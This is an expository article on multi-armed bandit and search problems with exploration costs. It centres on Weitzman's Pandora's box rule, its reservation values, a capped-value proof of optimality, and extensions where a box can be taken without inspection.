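# Bandit problems with exploration costs: paying for new options before their quality is known

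## What it means to pay for a new option

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a person chooses repeatedly among several options and learns how good they are by using them. In each period she picks one option and collects its reward, and she wants the total to be as large as possible. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine. A gambler in front of a row of these machines has to decide where to put each coin, and apart from whatever she believed beforehand, her only evidence is what the machines have paid out so far. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives the examples of a news website that picks a headline for each visitor and sees whether the visitor clicks, and a shop that chooses a price for each customer.

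The literature calls an option an *arm* and a single use of it a *pull*. A pull yields a reward and usually some information about the arm. An arm that looks mediocre after three pulls may have given low rewards by chance, and the decision maker can't find that out without pulling it again. If she always pulls the arm with the best record so far (*exploitation*), she may settle permanently on an inferior one, but if she keeps checking the others (*exploration*), she gives up reward.

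How much checking is worthwhile depends on how long the information will be useful. Some models fix a *horizon*, $T$, the number of periods in which the decision-maker chooses. Others let the choices go on for ever and multiply a reward by a *discount factor*, $\beta$, between 0 and 1, for each period of waiting, so that a reward of 1 three periods from now counts as $\beta^3$ today. An example in Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) uses an interest rate of 10 per cent per period, which makes $\beta$ about 0.91. Weitzman adds in a footnote that $1-\beta$ can also stand for the chance that an accident ends the search and wipes out the rewards. On roughly that reading, a discount factor of 0.9 means a one-in-ten chance of stopping after each period, so the choices continue for ten periods on average.

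Her *prior* for an option is the set of qualities she thinks it might have before she tries it, with a probability for each. After each pull, she updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule. Banks and Sundaram (1994), in *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index*, note that the "state" of an arm in the classical model is her current belief about it. Pulling an arm changes only that arm's state. If she trusts her prior, finding the best policy is essentially a matter of computation, as Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) point out in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*. Without a prior she trusts, she needs a policy that does tolerably well whatever the truth is.

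### The cost of exploring when nobody charges for it

Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, measured the loss that occurs in every bandit problem because the player doesn't know which option is better. In his example, she makes $n$ tosses, choosing between two coins of unknown bias each time, and wins a dollar for each head. If she knew which coin was better, she would always toss it. Robbins calculated how much less she wins per toss under a few simple rules. If she picks a coin at random and keeps it, she can lose as much as 50 cents a toss on average, which happens when one coin always lands heads and the other never does. If she keeps a coin after a head and switches after a tail, she loses at most about 17 cents a toss in the long run. She can do better still by reserving some tosses for each coin in advance, spaced further and further apart, and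 using the coin with the better average on all the others. Her average loss per toss then approaches zero as $n$ grows.

Regret is how much less a policy is expected to earn, after fees, than a stated benchmark over the horizon $T$. If the benchmark is pulling the best arm every time, regret is $T\mu^*$ minus the policy's expected total reward net of fees, where $\mu^*$ is the best arm's average reward. Other benchmarks can give different values.

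Robbins's player pays no fee to learn. Her loss is the reward she forgoes while tossing the worse coin, and it depends on how much worse that coin is and how long she keeps tossing it. An explicit payment, by contrast, is due whether the option turns out well or badly. Forgone rewards and explicit payments often occur together. Weitzman's shopper, who is looking for a low price, bears the cost of each store visit and also goes without the article while she looks, and he counts both as search costs. A payment can also matter when there is no forgone reward. If an untried option already looks better on average than the one in hand, a player gives up no expected reward by trying it, but a large enough fee can still deter her.

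### Four kinds of payment

The cleanest case is a fee that reveals at once what an option is worth. Driving to a shop to learn its price is like this: the petrol is gone, but she now knows the price. Weitzman's leading example is a firm's research department with two candidate technologies for making the same product. Developing one of them costs 15 and takes a period, after which the firm knows whether the technology saves it 100 or only 55. His general version has closed boxes, each with an opening fee and a known distribution of prizes. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, stress that she pays for every box she opens and keeps the prize from only one, so she has to ask at each step whether the best prize so far is already good enough. (Weitzman's answer runs through the reservation value, the sure payoff that would make her indifferent between taking it and paying to open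 a given box.)

When Weitzman applies the model to job search, he treats the prize as the present value of all future wages at a firm. A box's single prize can therefore represent the stream of rewards from an arm that the searcher would keep pulling forever once she had chosen it.

Some fees let a person try an option without revealing its quality. Someone who pays a gym's joining fee finds out whether she likes the place only gradually, by visiting. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, models a fee of this kind. A problem-solver can pay $c$ at any moment to think up a new approach, which is either valid or flawed, and she can learn which only by working on it and seeing whether a breakthrough comes. Suppose, to simplify Wu's setting, that half of all approaches are valid and that she knows a valid one produces breakthroughs at a rate of one per month of work. After one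 month without a breakthrough, the chance that her approach is valid falls from 0.5 to about 0.27, and after two months to about 0.12. It never reaches zero, so she can never be certain that the approach is flawed and has to decide when to give up. When learning is gradual and the options are independent, the standard tool is the Gittins index, which is the sure payment per period that would make her indifferent between taking it and continuing with an option she is free to quit.

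The trip to the shop and the gym's joining fee are both *acquisition fees*, which she pays only once for each option. Other payments recur. Someone who changes her diet to lower her cholesterol gets whatever benefit the diet brings whether or not she checks, but she must pay a laboratory for a blood test each time she wants to know whether it has worked. In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) study a learner who earns a reward in every period but sees it only if she pays a charge $c$. They mention clinical trials, where only expensive medical tests show how the patients fared. *Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations* (2014) studies a version in which the player may see the rewards of any number of arms in a round, at $c$ each, so looking and choosing become separate decisions.

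The remaining kind of payment is a charge for each switch. A worker who moves between two towns for jobs pays for a removal van every time, including when she moves back. Banks and Sundaram added such charges to the bandit model with the labour market in mind. Leaving arm $i$ costs $d_i$ and arriving at arm $j$ costs $c_j$, so switching from $i$ to $j$ costs $d_i + c_j$. They contrast this with Weitzman's boxes, where the searcher pays on first use and can return later for free.

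### One new option, with a fee and without

Suppose a decision maker has a known option that pays 0.5 in every period and one new option. With probability 0.2 the new option pays 1 in every period, and otherwise it always pays 0, so one pull reveals which kind it is.

In the first period, trying it brings in 0.2 on average instead of 0.5, a loss of 0.3. After that she does better on average. With probability 0.2 she has found an option that pays 1, and she keeps it. With probability 0.8 she goes back to the known option and its 0.5. That comes to $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$ per period, a gain of 0.1 in each later period. With an acquisition fee of $c$ and $T$ periods to go, her expected net gain from trying is

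$$0.1\,(T-1) - 0.3 - c,$$

which is positive when $T > 4 + 10c$. Without a fee she breaks even at 4 periods, and the new option is worth trying from 5 periods on. With a fee of 2 she breaks even at 24, and it is worth trying from 25 on.

The new option fails four times out of five, and its average reward is less than half of what she already has. It is still worth trying, because she can drop it after one bad result or keep it for all the remaining periods after a good one. A one-off fee of 2 comes to 0.08 a period when spread over 25 periods and 0.02 when spread over 100. Whether she should pay depends on how many periods remain, so in a run of 100 periods she should pay 2 for the new option up to period 76. In period 77 she would only break even, and after that she should refuse, although the option is as good as it was at the start.

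She also has no reason to delay the trial. Each period of delay reduces the gain by 0.1, so she should try the option at once or never. Krueger and colleagues make a related argument about charges for observations. If she declines to pay now, she will have the same information next period but fewer periods left in which to use what she learns, so finding out can only be worth less.

With a discount factor $\beta$ and an infinite horizon, gains of 0.1 per period from the second period onwards are worth $0.1\beta/(1-\beta)$ today. The free option is worth trying when $\beta$ is above 0.75, and an option with a fee of 2 is worth trying when $\beta$ is above $23/24$, about 0.958. If $1-\beta$ is the chance that everything stops after each period, these thresholds correspond to average durations of 4 and 24 periods, which match the earlier break-even horizons.

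In this example the forgone 0.3 behaves just like a fee, because one pull is enough to judge the new option. If the option were noisier and she needed many pulls, the forgone reward would grow while the acquisition fee stayed at 2. If the new option instead paid 1 with probability 0.6, trying it would raise her expected reward even in the first period, so she would forgo nothing. She would then try a free option with only one period left, but with a fee of 2 she would still need 8 periods.

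The kind of payment matters as well as its size. The table uses the original odds and sets every charge at 2. She starts on the known option, and a switch costs 2 in either direction.

| What she pays 2 for | Expected payments if she tries | Worth trying from |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the new option's value before using it | 2 | 21 periods |
| The right to start using it | 2 | 25 periods |
| Each observation of its reward | 2, since one observation settles the matter | 25 periods |
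| Each switch | 2 to go, plus 2 to return with probability 0.8: 3.6 | 41 periods |

Learning the value in advance lets her avoid the poor first period, so 21 periods are enough. The charge for observations matches the acquisition fee only because one observation is enough. She would have to pay the charge repeatedly if the option were noisier.

### Where the models came from

William Thompson studied the problem in 1933 with clinical trials in mind, where the question is which treatment to give the next patient. Robbins, who does not cite him, came to it two decades later from sequential statistics. Statisticians had been used to fixing the size of a sample before the experiment began. The first departure from this was in industrial quality control, where Dodge and Romig's inspection scheme for factory lots called for a second sample only when the first was inconclusive. During the Second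 World War, Abraham Wald and others developed tests that could stop after any observation. Robbins went further and let the results determine which population to sample next. The National Academy of Sciences memoir of Robbins (2024) lists this among the research areas he created when he was still fairly new to statistics. He had also already considered explicit payment. He remarked that if a player choosing between two coins must pay a fixed amount $c$ for each toss, she may stop once it seems fairly certain that neither coin is worth that much. The problem then becomes one of choosing among three populations, the third being, in effect, not to toss.

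The fee for opening a box comes from the economics of search. According to Weitzman, economists had written extensively about searchers whose unopened alternatives were all alike, so the only question was when to stop. He let the alternatives differ, so he also had to work out which to open first. Economists studied bandit problems too. *Bandit Problems* (2008), Bergemann and Välimäki's entry in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, cites Rothschild's 1974 bandit theory of market pricing and Roberts and Weitzman's 1981 work on criteria for funding research and development.

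In the 1970s, John Gittins showed that when a single resource must go to one of several competing projects at a time, it is optimal to score each project separately and give the resource to the project with the highest score. Glazebrook, Hodge and colleagues (2014) trace this history in *Stochastic scheduling*. Weitzman's research department faces a closely related problem, and Scully and Terenin now use his boxes as the simplest concrete example of Gittins's method.

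## One payment reveals the value: Weitzman's rule

Weitzman named the searcher Pandora, with an apology in a footnote to connoisseurs of Greek mythology, and economists still call her situation Pandora's problem. She faces $n$ closed boxes and knows the odds of each possible prize. Opening box $i$ costs her $c_i$ and reveals its prize, $v_i$. The prizes are independent, so opening one box teaches her nothing about the others. She opens boxes one at a time, in any order, and can stop whenever she likes and take the best prize she has found, even if she found it several boxes ago. She can't take a box that she hasn't opened. If $S$ is the set of boxes she has opened by the time she stops, she ends up with

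$$\max_{i\in S} v_i-\sum_{i\in S} c_i,$$

and she wants the average of this to be as large as possible. She also has a fallback that she can collect instead of any prize. It is zero below unless another figure appears.

A complete plan would have to specify what she does after every possible sequence of discoveries. Beyhaghi and Kleinberg (2019), in *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, count $s^n$ of these histories for $n$ boxes that can each hold $s$ different prizes. With 20 boxes and 10 possible prizes in each, there are $10^{20}$. Weitzman pointed out that she can forget most of the history, because only the best prize so far and the set of boxes still closed matter to her next move. But 20 boxes have more than a million subsets, so the problem still isn't easy.

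### One number for each box

Weitzman's solution needs only one number per box. Take box $i$ on its own, and suppose Pandora already has a sure payoff $z$ in hand. If she stops, she gets $z$. If she opens the box, she pays $c_i$ and then has the better of $z$ and the prize. The reservation value $z_i$ makes the two equal:

$$z_i=-c_i+\mathbb{E}\big[\max(v_i,z_i)\big],\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\max(v_i-z_i,\,0)\big]=c_i.$$

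In the second form, the left side is the average amount by which the prize exceeds $z_i$, counted as zero when the prize is below $z_i$, and the right side is the fee. Raising $z_i$ shrinks the left side until it reaches zero, so each box with a positive fee has exactly one reservation value.

Pandora then follows a rule with two parts:

- If she opens a box, she opens the closed box with the highest reservation value.
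- She stops when the best prize in hand exceeds the reservation value of every closed box, and takes that prize.

The fallback counts as a prize in hand, so she opens nothing if every reservation value is below it. If two boxes have the same reservation value, she can open either first. She can write down the order before she starts, and what she finds affects only how far down the list she goes. Since the boxes with the highest reservation values come first, the prize she would settle for falls as the search goes on.

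A box's reservation value depends only on its own odds and fee. If someone offers her another box halfway through, she computes its reservation value and adds the box to her ranking, leaving the order of the other boxes unchanged.

### The box that looks worse goes first

*Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) uses the two technologies from Weitzman's research department example, without interest or delays. Box A costs 15 to open and contains 55 or 100 with equal probability. Box B costs 20 to open and contains 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing.

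Box A looks better in almost every way. Its average prize is 77.5 against 48, it is cheaper to open, its worst prize is 55 against 0, and its prizes vary much less. Weitzman supposed that most economists or engineers would develop it first.

If Pandora already holds a payoff between 55 and 100, only the 100 in box A can beat it, so A's reservation value solves $0.5\,(100-z_A)=15$, which gives $z_A=70$. For box B, $0.2\,(240-z_B)=20$ gives $z_B=140$. Pandora should therefore open B first.

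Weitzman also interprets a box's reservation value as what an unlimited supply of copies of that box would be worth to Pandora. With copies of box A, she would open boxes until she found a 100, which would take two boxes and 30 in fees on average and leave her with 70. With copies of box B, she would open five on average, pay 100 in fees, and end up with 140.

It is also possible to compare the two orders directly. If she starts with B and finds 240, she stops, because 240 is far above A's reservation value. If B is empty, she opens A and takes whatever it contains. Her expected net gain is

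$$-20+0.2\times 240+0.8\times(-15+77.5)=78.$$

If she starts with A, she will want to open B whatever she finds. Even with 100 in hand, opening B leaves her with an average of $-20+0.2\times240+0.8\times100=108$ after the fee. So she always pays both fees, 35 in total, for an average prize of 110, and her expected net gain is 75.

She ends up with the same prize in either order, so the difference of 3 comes entirely from the fees. If she starts with B, she avoids A's fee of 15 one time in five. If she starts with A, she always pays B's fee as well, because no prize in A is good enough to end the search.

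A is still the more valuable box. It adds 50 to the 28 she would net on average without it, while B adds only 15.5 to the 62.5 she would net without it. She takes A's prize four times out of five. Weitzman concluded that how much a project is worth is a separate question from when to research it.

His printed version includes the 10 per cent interest rate, and A takes one period to develop and B takes two. If $\beta_i$ is the discount factor for the wait for box $i$'s contents, the reservation value solves

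$$c_i=\beta_i\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(v_i-z_i,0)\big]-(1-\beta_i)\,z_i.$$

The reservation values are then about 55.8 for A and 58.0 for B. The longer wait nearly eliminates B's lead, and she would now stop searching if she found a prize of 100 in A. Starting with B is still slightly better, with an expected present value of 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with A.

### Why spread is worth paying for

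Pandora can leave a bad prize in its box, so she loses only the fee. A very good prize has its own value and also saves her the fees for opening more boxes. For this reason, prizes below a box's reservation value don't affect that value. If box A's bad prize were 0 instead of 55, its reservation value would still be 70 and Pandora would still open B first, but her expected net gain would drop from 78 to 56.

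Spread at the top has the opposite effect. Sato and Shirakawa (2026), in *Feasible Search Behavior*, work out how far spread can move a box's reservation value when its average prize and fee stay the same. The value is lowest when the box is certain to contain its average prize, and it then equals the average minus the fee. It is highest when the box contains either the best possible prize or the worst, and it then equals the best prize minus $c/p$, where $c$ is the fee and $p$ is the chance of getting the best prize. Every value in between is possible. A box that certainly contained 48 and cost 20 to open would have a reservation value of 28, and Pandora would leave it until after A. Box B has the same average and fee, but its reservation value is 140.

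When their searcher opens a box, she gets a signal instead of seeing the prize, and she uses it to form a new estimate of what the prize is worth. The rule works the same way with the estimate in place of the prize, provided that she pays once per box and learns nothing more before she chooses. A vague inspection keeps the estimates closer to the average than a precise one does, which lowers the reservation value. Economists call a change that spreads the possible values more widely without moving their average a *mean-preserving spread*, and *Attraction Via Prices and Information* (2024) states generally that such a change never lowers a reservation value. The reservation value depends on the average excess above $z_i$, with any shortfall counted as zero, so moving probability outwards can raise that average but can't reduce it.

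When a box contains either a prize $R$, with probability $p$, or nothing, its reservation value is $R-c/p$. Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, apply this to proposals that may prove impossible to carry out, such as ways of structuring a merger. If every box has the same $R$, Pandora should open the one with the highest chance of success per unit of fee, $p/c$. Weitzman noted that this was already a well-known rule for finding a lost object, where the searcher looks first wherever an hour of searching is most likely to find it.

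Pandora can open boxes in the wrong order if she ignores reservation values and picks the box that would add most to her expected result if she stopped after it. In an example from Scully and Terenin, she has 10 in hand and each box costs 1 to open. Box C contains 14 with probability one half, box D contains 18 with probability one fifth, and both are otherwise empty. Opening C and then stopping would add 1 to her expected result, while opening D and then stopping would add only 0.6. But the reservation values are 12 for C and 13 for D, so she should open D first, which yields 11.4 on average, compared with 11.3 if she opens C first.

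The advantage has a different source than in the research example. If she opens C first and finds 14, she stops and never learns whether D contained 18. Opening D first raises her average fees from 1.5 to 1.8 and her average prize from 12.8 to 13.2. The loss from looking only one step ahead is small here, but Scully and Terenin cite a construction by Sahil Singla in which it can be arbitrarily large.

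### Why no policy does better

In *Descending Price Optimally Coordinates Search*, Kleinberg, Waggoner and Weyl (2016) studied auctions in which bidders must pay to learn what an item is worth to them. They also found a short proof that Pandora's rule is optimal, based on an idea from finance.

Imagine an investor who offers to pay the fee for box $i$. In return, if Pandora takes the prize and it is worth more than $z_i$, the investor gets the excess. For box A the investor pays 15 and collects 30 when she takes a prize of 100. For box B the investor pays 20 and collects 100 when she takes 240. By the definition of the reservation value the average excess equals the fee, so the investor breaks even as long as Pandora always takes a prize that exceeds $z_i$. She now opens boxes for nothing, but the most she can get from box $i$ is

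$$\kappa_i=\min(v_i,z_i),$$

which is the box's *capped value*. Box A's capped value is 55 or 70 with equal odds, and box B's is 140 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0. Their averages are 62.5 and 28, exactly what Pandora would net from each box if it were the only one. (Kleinberg and colleagues call $\kappa_i$ the "covered call value", after a position in options trading. Other authors call it the deferred, effective or surrogate value.)

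The proof works without the investor. For any policy, let $O_i$ be 1 if Pandora opens box $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $K_i$ be 1 if she keeps its prize and 0 otherwise. Box $i$ then contributes $\mathbb{E}[K_iv_i-O_ic_i]$ to her expected result.

When she decides whether to open box $i$, she hasn't seen $v_i$, and the other boxes have taught her nothing about it. So $O_i$ is independent of $v_i$, and she can replace the fee by the average excess that defines $z_i$:

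$$\mathbb{E}[O_i c_i]=\mathbb{E}\big[O_i\max(v_i-z_i,0)\big].$$

She can keep a prize only if she has opened its box, so $K_i\le O_i$. Putting $K_i$ in place of $O_i$ on the right therefore either reduces what she subtracts or leaves it the same, and

$$\mathbb{E}[K_iv_i-O_ic_i]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[K_i\big(v_i-\max(v_i-z_i,0)\big)\big]=\mathbb{E}[K_i\kappa_i].$$

The two sides are equal if she never opens a box, finds a prize above its reservation value, and then leaves that prize behind.

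She keeps at most one prize, so the sum of $K_i\kappa_i$ over all the boxes is at most the largest capped value. (The fallback counts as a box she opened for free at the start, with its own value as its capped value.) Therefore no policy can average more than $\mathbb{E}[\max_i\kappa_i]$.

Pandora reaches this ceiling if she follows the rule. Suppose she opens box $i$ and finds a prize above $z_i$. She opened $i$ because no closed box had a higher reservation value and no prize in hand exceeded $z_i$. The new prize is therefore higher than every remaining reservation value and every earlier prize, so she stops and takes it. This makes the inequality above an equality for every box.

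She also always finishes with the box that has the largest capped value. Let $k$ be the box whose prize she keeps and $j$ any other box. If $j$ is still closed, then $z_j\le z_k$, because she opened $k$ instead of $j$, and $z_j\le v_k$, because she was willing to stop. If $j$ is open, then $v_j\le v_k$, because she took the best prize. If she opened $j$ after $k$, then $z_j\le z_k$. If she opened it before $k$, then $v_j\le z_k$, since otherwise she would have stopped before opening $k$. In every case $\kappa_j$ is at most $v_k$ and at most $z_k$, so $\kappa_j\le\kappa_k$. Her expected result is therefore $\mathbb{E}[\max_i\kappa_i]$, and no policy does better.

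For boxes A and B there are only four cases to check.

| Prize in A | Prize in B | Probability | Capped values (A, B) | Larger capped value | Net result, B first | Net result, A first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 240 | 0.1 | 70, 140 | 140 | 220 | 205 |
| 55 | 240 | 0.1 | 55, 140 | 140 | 220 | 205 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.4 | 70, 0 | 70 | 65 | 65 |
| 55 | 0 | 0.4 | 55, 0 | 55 | 20 | 20 |
| Average | | | | 78 | 78 | 75 |

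The larger capped value and the net result from opening B first are equal on average but far apart in individual cases, because the capped value spreads the fee over all the times she might pay it. The table also shows why starting with A loses 3 on average. One time in ten she finds 100 in box A, which is 30 above its reservation value, and leaves it for the 240, so the average loss is 0.1 × 30 = 3.

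The same formula gives the value of continuing from any point in the search. If $y$ is the best prize so far, Pandora's expected payoff from there is the average of the largest among $y$ and the capped values of the boxes still closed. With 55 in hand and B closed, that is $0.2\times140+0.8\times55=72$. Scully and Terenin give their own proof by taking this formula as a guess and checking that it satisfies the step-by-step equation for the best possible value.

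According to Beyhaghi and Cai, Armstrong (2017) and Choi, Dai and Kim (2018) each found the capped value independently in economic research on consumer search. They wanted to know which seller a shopper ends up buying from. She buys from the seller with the highest capped value, as long as it beats her outside option, so an economist can work out each seller's sales without tracing every sequence of shops she might visit.

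### The original proof

Weitzman proved the rule in 1979 by a different method, showing that any departure from it can be improved. His proof is by induction on the number of closed boxes. With one closed box, the rule follows from the definition of the reservation value. Suppose the rule is right for $m$ boxes, and Pandora faces $m+1$. If her best prize so far exceeds every reservation value, she would stop after opening any one box, and that single opening isn't worth its cost. If her best prize is below the highest reservation value, opening the box with that value and then stopping is better than stopping now.

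The order in which she opens the boxes is harder to justify. Let $j$ be the box with the highest reservation value, and suppose she opens some other box $k$ first and follows the rule from then on. Weitzman compared this with another plan: open $j$, stop if its prize is at least as large as the second-highest reservation value, and otherwise open $k$ and then follow the rule. The new plan may not be optimal, since $k$ may not be next in line, but it only has to beat the plan that starts with $k$. He used the definition of the reservation value to eliminate the two fees and wrote the new plan's advantage as a sum of five terms, the first positive and the others nonnegative, so starting with $k$ can't be best.

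His proof covers delays and interest, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues assume that Pandora learns each prize at once and doesn't discount. But he compares one plan with another, which doesn't show how much the best plan is worth. The capped values give the best plan's value and an upper bound on the value of every other policy, so they are useful even in problems where nobody knows the best policy.

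Weitzman's result can also be derived from bandit theory. John Gittins's theorem on competing projects was already a few years old when Weitzman reached his result without it, and researchers noticed the connection only later. Olszewski and Weber (2015), in *A more general Pandora's rule?*, explain it by treating each box as an arm. The first pull costs $c_i$ and reveals the prize, and a later pull collects the prize and ends the whole problem. The reservation value is then the arm's Gittins index, and the optimality of Pandora's rule follows from Gittins's theorem.

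### What the proof assumes

Weitzman warned that the rule depends on his simplifying assumptions "more crucially than might be supposed". The proof with capped values shows where each of the main assumptions is used.

| Premise | Where the proof needs it |
|---|---|
| Pandora knows the odds for each box | Working out $z_i$, and replacing the fee by the average excess over $z_i$ |
| The prizes are independent | The same replacement, which fails if her reasons for opening box $i$ contain information about $v_i$ |
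| She must open a box before she can take it | The step $K_i\le O_i$ |
| She keeps only one prize | The step from the sum of the $K_i\kappa_i$ to the largest capped value |
| She can return to an earlier prize (recall) | Showing that she finishes with the largest capped value |

The first four assumptions are needed for the ceiling itself. If Pandora could take box A without opening it, she would get 77.5 on average, well above its average capped value of 62.5. Doval's (2017) *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* attributes the rule's simplicity to the assumption that a box must be opened before it is taken. Keeping a single prize is a natural assumption for someone buying a house, but not for the student in Olszewski and Weber's example, who benefits from every course she takes while looking for a major. And if opening one box changes the odds for another, or if Pandora has to discover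 the odds as she goes, she can't calculate the reservation values once and for all.

Recall is different, because the ceiling holds without it. A searcher who can't go back to an earlier box has fewer policies to choose from, so she can't do better than $\mathbb{E}[\max_i\kappa_i]$, but she may do worse. In the example with 10 in hand, there is a 40 per cent chance that both other boxes are empty, in which case Pandora goes back to the 10. If opening a box meant losing the 10, she could expect at most 7.4 from continuing, so she would do better to take the 10 at once.

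Pandora may also lose her freedom over the order and timing of the search. She may have to open one box to get at another, as in *Pandora's Box Problem with Order Constraints* (Boodaghians, Lazos and colleagues, 2020), where a funding agency must pay for early research before the later stages become available. Some boxes may have deadlines, as in *A 1/2-Approximation for Pandora's Problem with Deadlines* (2026), or she may have to open boxes in groups and pay a set-up cost for each group, as in *Batched Pandora's Box* (2026). In each case she can't beat the ceiling, and she may fall short of it if she follows the order of the reservation values. Even a limit on the number of boxes can make that order the wrong one to follow. If Pandora could open only one of Weitzman's two boxes, she should choose A, which nets 62.5 against B's 28, even though B has twice the reservation value.

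Pandora doesn't need to know the fees exactly. Weitzman noted that if they vary at random and independently of everything else, she can put their averages into the formula and follow the same rule.

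## Where the fixed-order rule stops being optimal

Weitzman's searcher has to open a box before she can take it. Employers aren't bound in this way, since a firm can hire a strong candidate without an interview. If Pandora has the same freedom, she can do better with the two boxes from the research example, A (a fee of 15 for 55 or 100) and B (a fee of 20 for a one-in-five chance of 240). She still opens B first, but if it is empty she now takes A unopened, which is worth 77.5 on average. Her expected net gain is

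$$-20+0.2\times240+0.8\times77.5=90,$$

compared with 78 when she must open whatever she takes. The difference of 12 is A's fee, which she saves four times out of five.

### When a look is not worth its price

Doval adds a second number to each box, the *backup value*. This is the sure payoff that would make Pandora indifferent between opening the box and taking it unopened. Opening a box protects her from a bad prize, but only if she has something better to fall back on. The backup value $x^B$ therefore solves

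$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(x^B-v,\,0)\big]=c.$$

For box B this gives $0.8\,x^B=20$, so $x^B=25$. If B is the only closed box and Pandora has less than 25 in hand, she should take B unopened. If she has between 25 and B's reservation value of 140, she should open it, and if she has more than 140, she should keep what she has.

Box A's backup value of 85 is above its reservation value of 70, so she should never open it. Opening it helps most when she has exactly 77.5 in hand, and even then it raises her expected prize by only 11.25, which is less than the fee of 15. Doval proves that some optimal policy leaves such a box closed however many other boxes there are.

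Optional opening can also change the order. In Doval's example, a student has offers from several schools, visiting any of them costs 0.25, and her fallback is worth zero.

| School | What it is worth to her | Average | Reservation value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe school | 1, 2 or 5, with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Coin-flip school | 0 or 3, equally likely | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Long shot | 0, 1.5 or 10, with probabilities 0.667, 0.283 and 0.05 | 0.925 | 5 |

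Suppose first that she has no offer from the long shot. If she had to visit before enrolling, she would start with the safe school and expect 2.5625. If she can enrol unseen, she should start with the coin-flip school. If it turns out to be worth 0, she enrols at the safe school without a visit, because the safe school is always worth more than 0. If it turns out to be worth 3, she visits the safe school in case it is worth 5. This plan is worth 2.625, while starting with the safe school is still worth 2.5625.

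With all three offers, she visits the long shot first. If it is worth 0, she continues with the coin-flip school, as above. If it is worth 1.5, she goes to the safe school next in Doval's solution, though starting with the coin-flip school would be worth exactly as much. A slightly better find breaks the tie. With 1.8 in hand, starting with the safe school is worth about 2.66, while starting with the coin-flip school is still worth 2.625. So she can't write down the best order before she sets out.

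*Pricing Pandora's Boxes* (2026) contains a similar case with two options, A and B, where A is worth 0.5 on average. A buyer who has nothing yet should inspect B first and keep A as a fallback to take without inspection. But a buyer who already holds something worth 0.5 doesn't need that fallback and should inspect A first.

No rule that gives each box a single score can produce this behaviour. Scully and Terenin say this is because a closed box can now be either opened or taken unopened, whereas Gittins's theorem covers only projects that one can continue or leave alone.

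### One switch at most

However, the order can't change arbitrarily. Fu, Li and Liu (2022), in *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, and Beyhaghi and Cai, in a research paper separate from their survey, independently proved that there is always an optimal policy with two phases. In such a policy, Pandora chooses in advance an order, a threshold for each step, and at most one box she is willing to take unseen.

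In the first phase she opens boxes in that order and ignores any find below the threshold. If she reaches the designated box, she takes it unopened. If a find exceeds the threshold, she no longer considers taking a box unopened and follows Weitzman's rule for all the boxes still closed, with her best find as the fallback. For the student, the designated box is the safe school, and the threshold after visiting the long shot is 1.5. If the long shot turns out to be worth less than that, her expected payoff is 2.625 regardless of its exact value, because she never goes back to it.

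The thresholds are easy to compute once Pandora has the order, but finding the best order is hard. Fu and colleagues proved this with a reduction from the classic puzzle of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. They turn each number into a box with a prize of 0, ½ or 1, and add two more boxes. One has a high fee and a high reservation value, so Pandora wants to take it unseen if every other box is empty but to open it at once if she finds a ½. The position of the other added box divides the number boxes into those before it and those after, and the best order makes the two sums as equal as possible. A fast method for finding the best order would therefore solve the puzzle, which is NP-hard, and no known method solves every large instance of it quickly. The proof needs the middle prize, because the problem is easy when every prize is 0 or 1.

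Both teams also found algorithms that come within any chosen percentage of the optimum in time that grows polynomially with the number of boxes. In Beyhaghi and Cai's version, the exponent rises as the permitted error shrinks, so the result is more theoretical than practical.

### Simple rules that come close

A much cruder method, using the better of two simple policies, guarantees at least half the optimal payoff. Beyhaghi and Kleinberg compare these policies. The first follows Weitzman's rule as if a box had to be opened before it could be taken, and the second takes the box with the highest average value without opening any. The optimal policy earns part of its payoff from boxes it opens and the rest from a box it takes unopened. Weitzman's rule earns at least as much as the first part, and the best unopened box is worth at least as much as the second, so the better of the two policies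 earns at least half the total.

Pandora can do better by choosing in advance at most one box that she will never open. She then treats that box as a guaranteed prize with no fee and applies Weitzman's rule to the whole set. With $n$ boxes there are only $n+1$ such plans to compare. In the research example, the best plan is never to open A, which earns the full 90. The student with two offers gets 2.5625 from her best plan, about 98 per cent of the optimum.

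Beyhaghi and Kleinberg proved that the best of these plans always earns at least 63 per cent of the optimum, and at least 80 per cent when there are two boxes. They conjectured that 80 per cent holds for any number of boxes. Guha, Munagala and Sarkar had already proved this in 2008 for boxes with finitely many possible prizes, but economists and most computer scientists didn't know of the work. It was about wireless networks, where a device can test a channel before transmitting or use it untested. Beyhaghi and Cai later extended the 80 per cent guarantee to all distributions. No higher guarantee is possible for these plans, because in some two-box cases the best one earns only 80 per cent.

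Scully and Doval (2024), in *Local hedging approximately solves Pandora's box problems with nonobligatory inspection*, study a buyer who must buy one item and wants to keep the price plus her inspection fees low. She flips a weighted coin for each item, and the result commits her either to inspecting it before buying or to never inspecting it. Then she follows Weitzman's rule. Her probability of choosing inspection depends only on the item's fee $c$, its average price $\mu$ and its reservation price $u$, which solves $\mathbb{E}[\max(u-\text{price},0)]=c$:

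$$p=\frac{\mu-u}{\mu-u+cu/\mu}\qquad\text{if }u<\mu,\text{ and }0\text{ otherwise}.$$

For example, an item that costs 0 or 100 with equal probability and 10 to inspect has $\mu=50$, $u=20$ and $p$ of about 0.88. The coin balances the loss from committing not to inspect, which gives up the chance to avoid a price of 100, against the loss from committing to inspect, which may mean paying 10 for information she doesn't need. Her expected cost is at most 1.18 times the lowest possible when all the items are like this one, and at most 4/3 times the lowest possible for any items.

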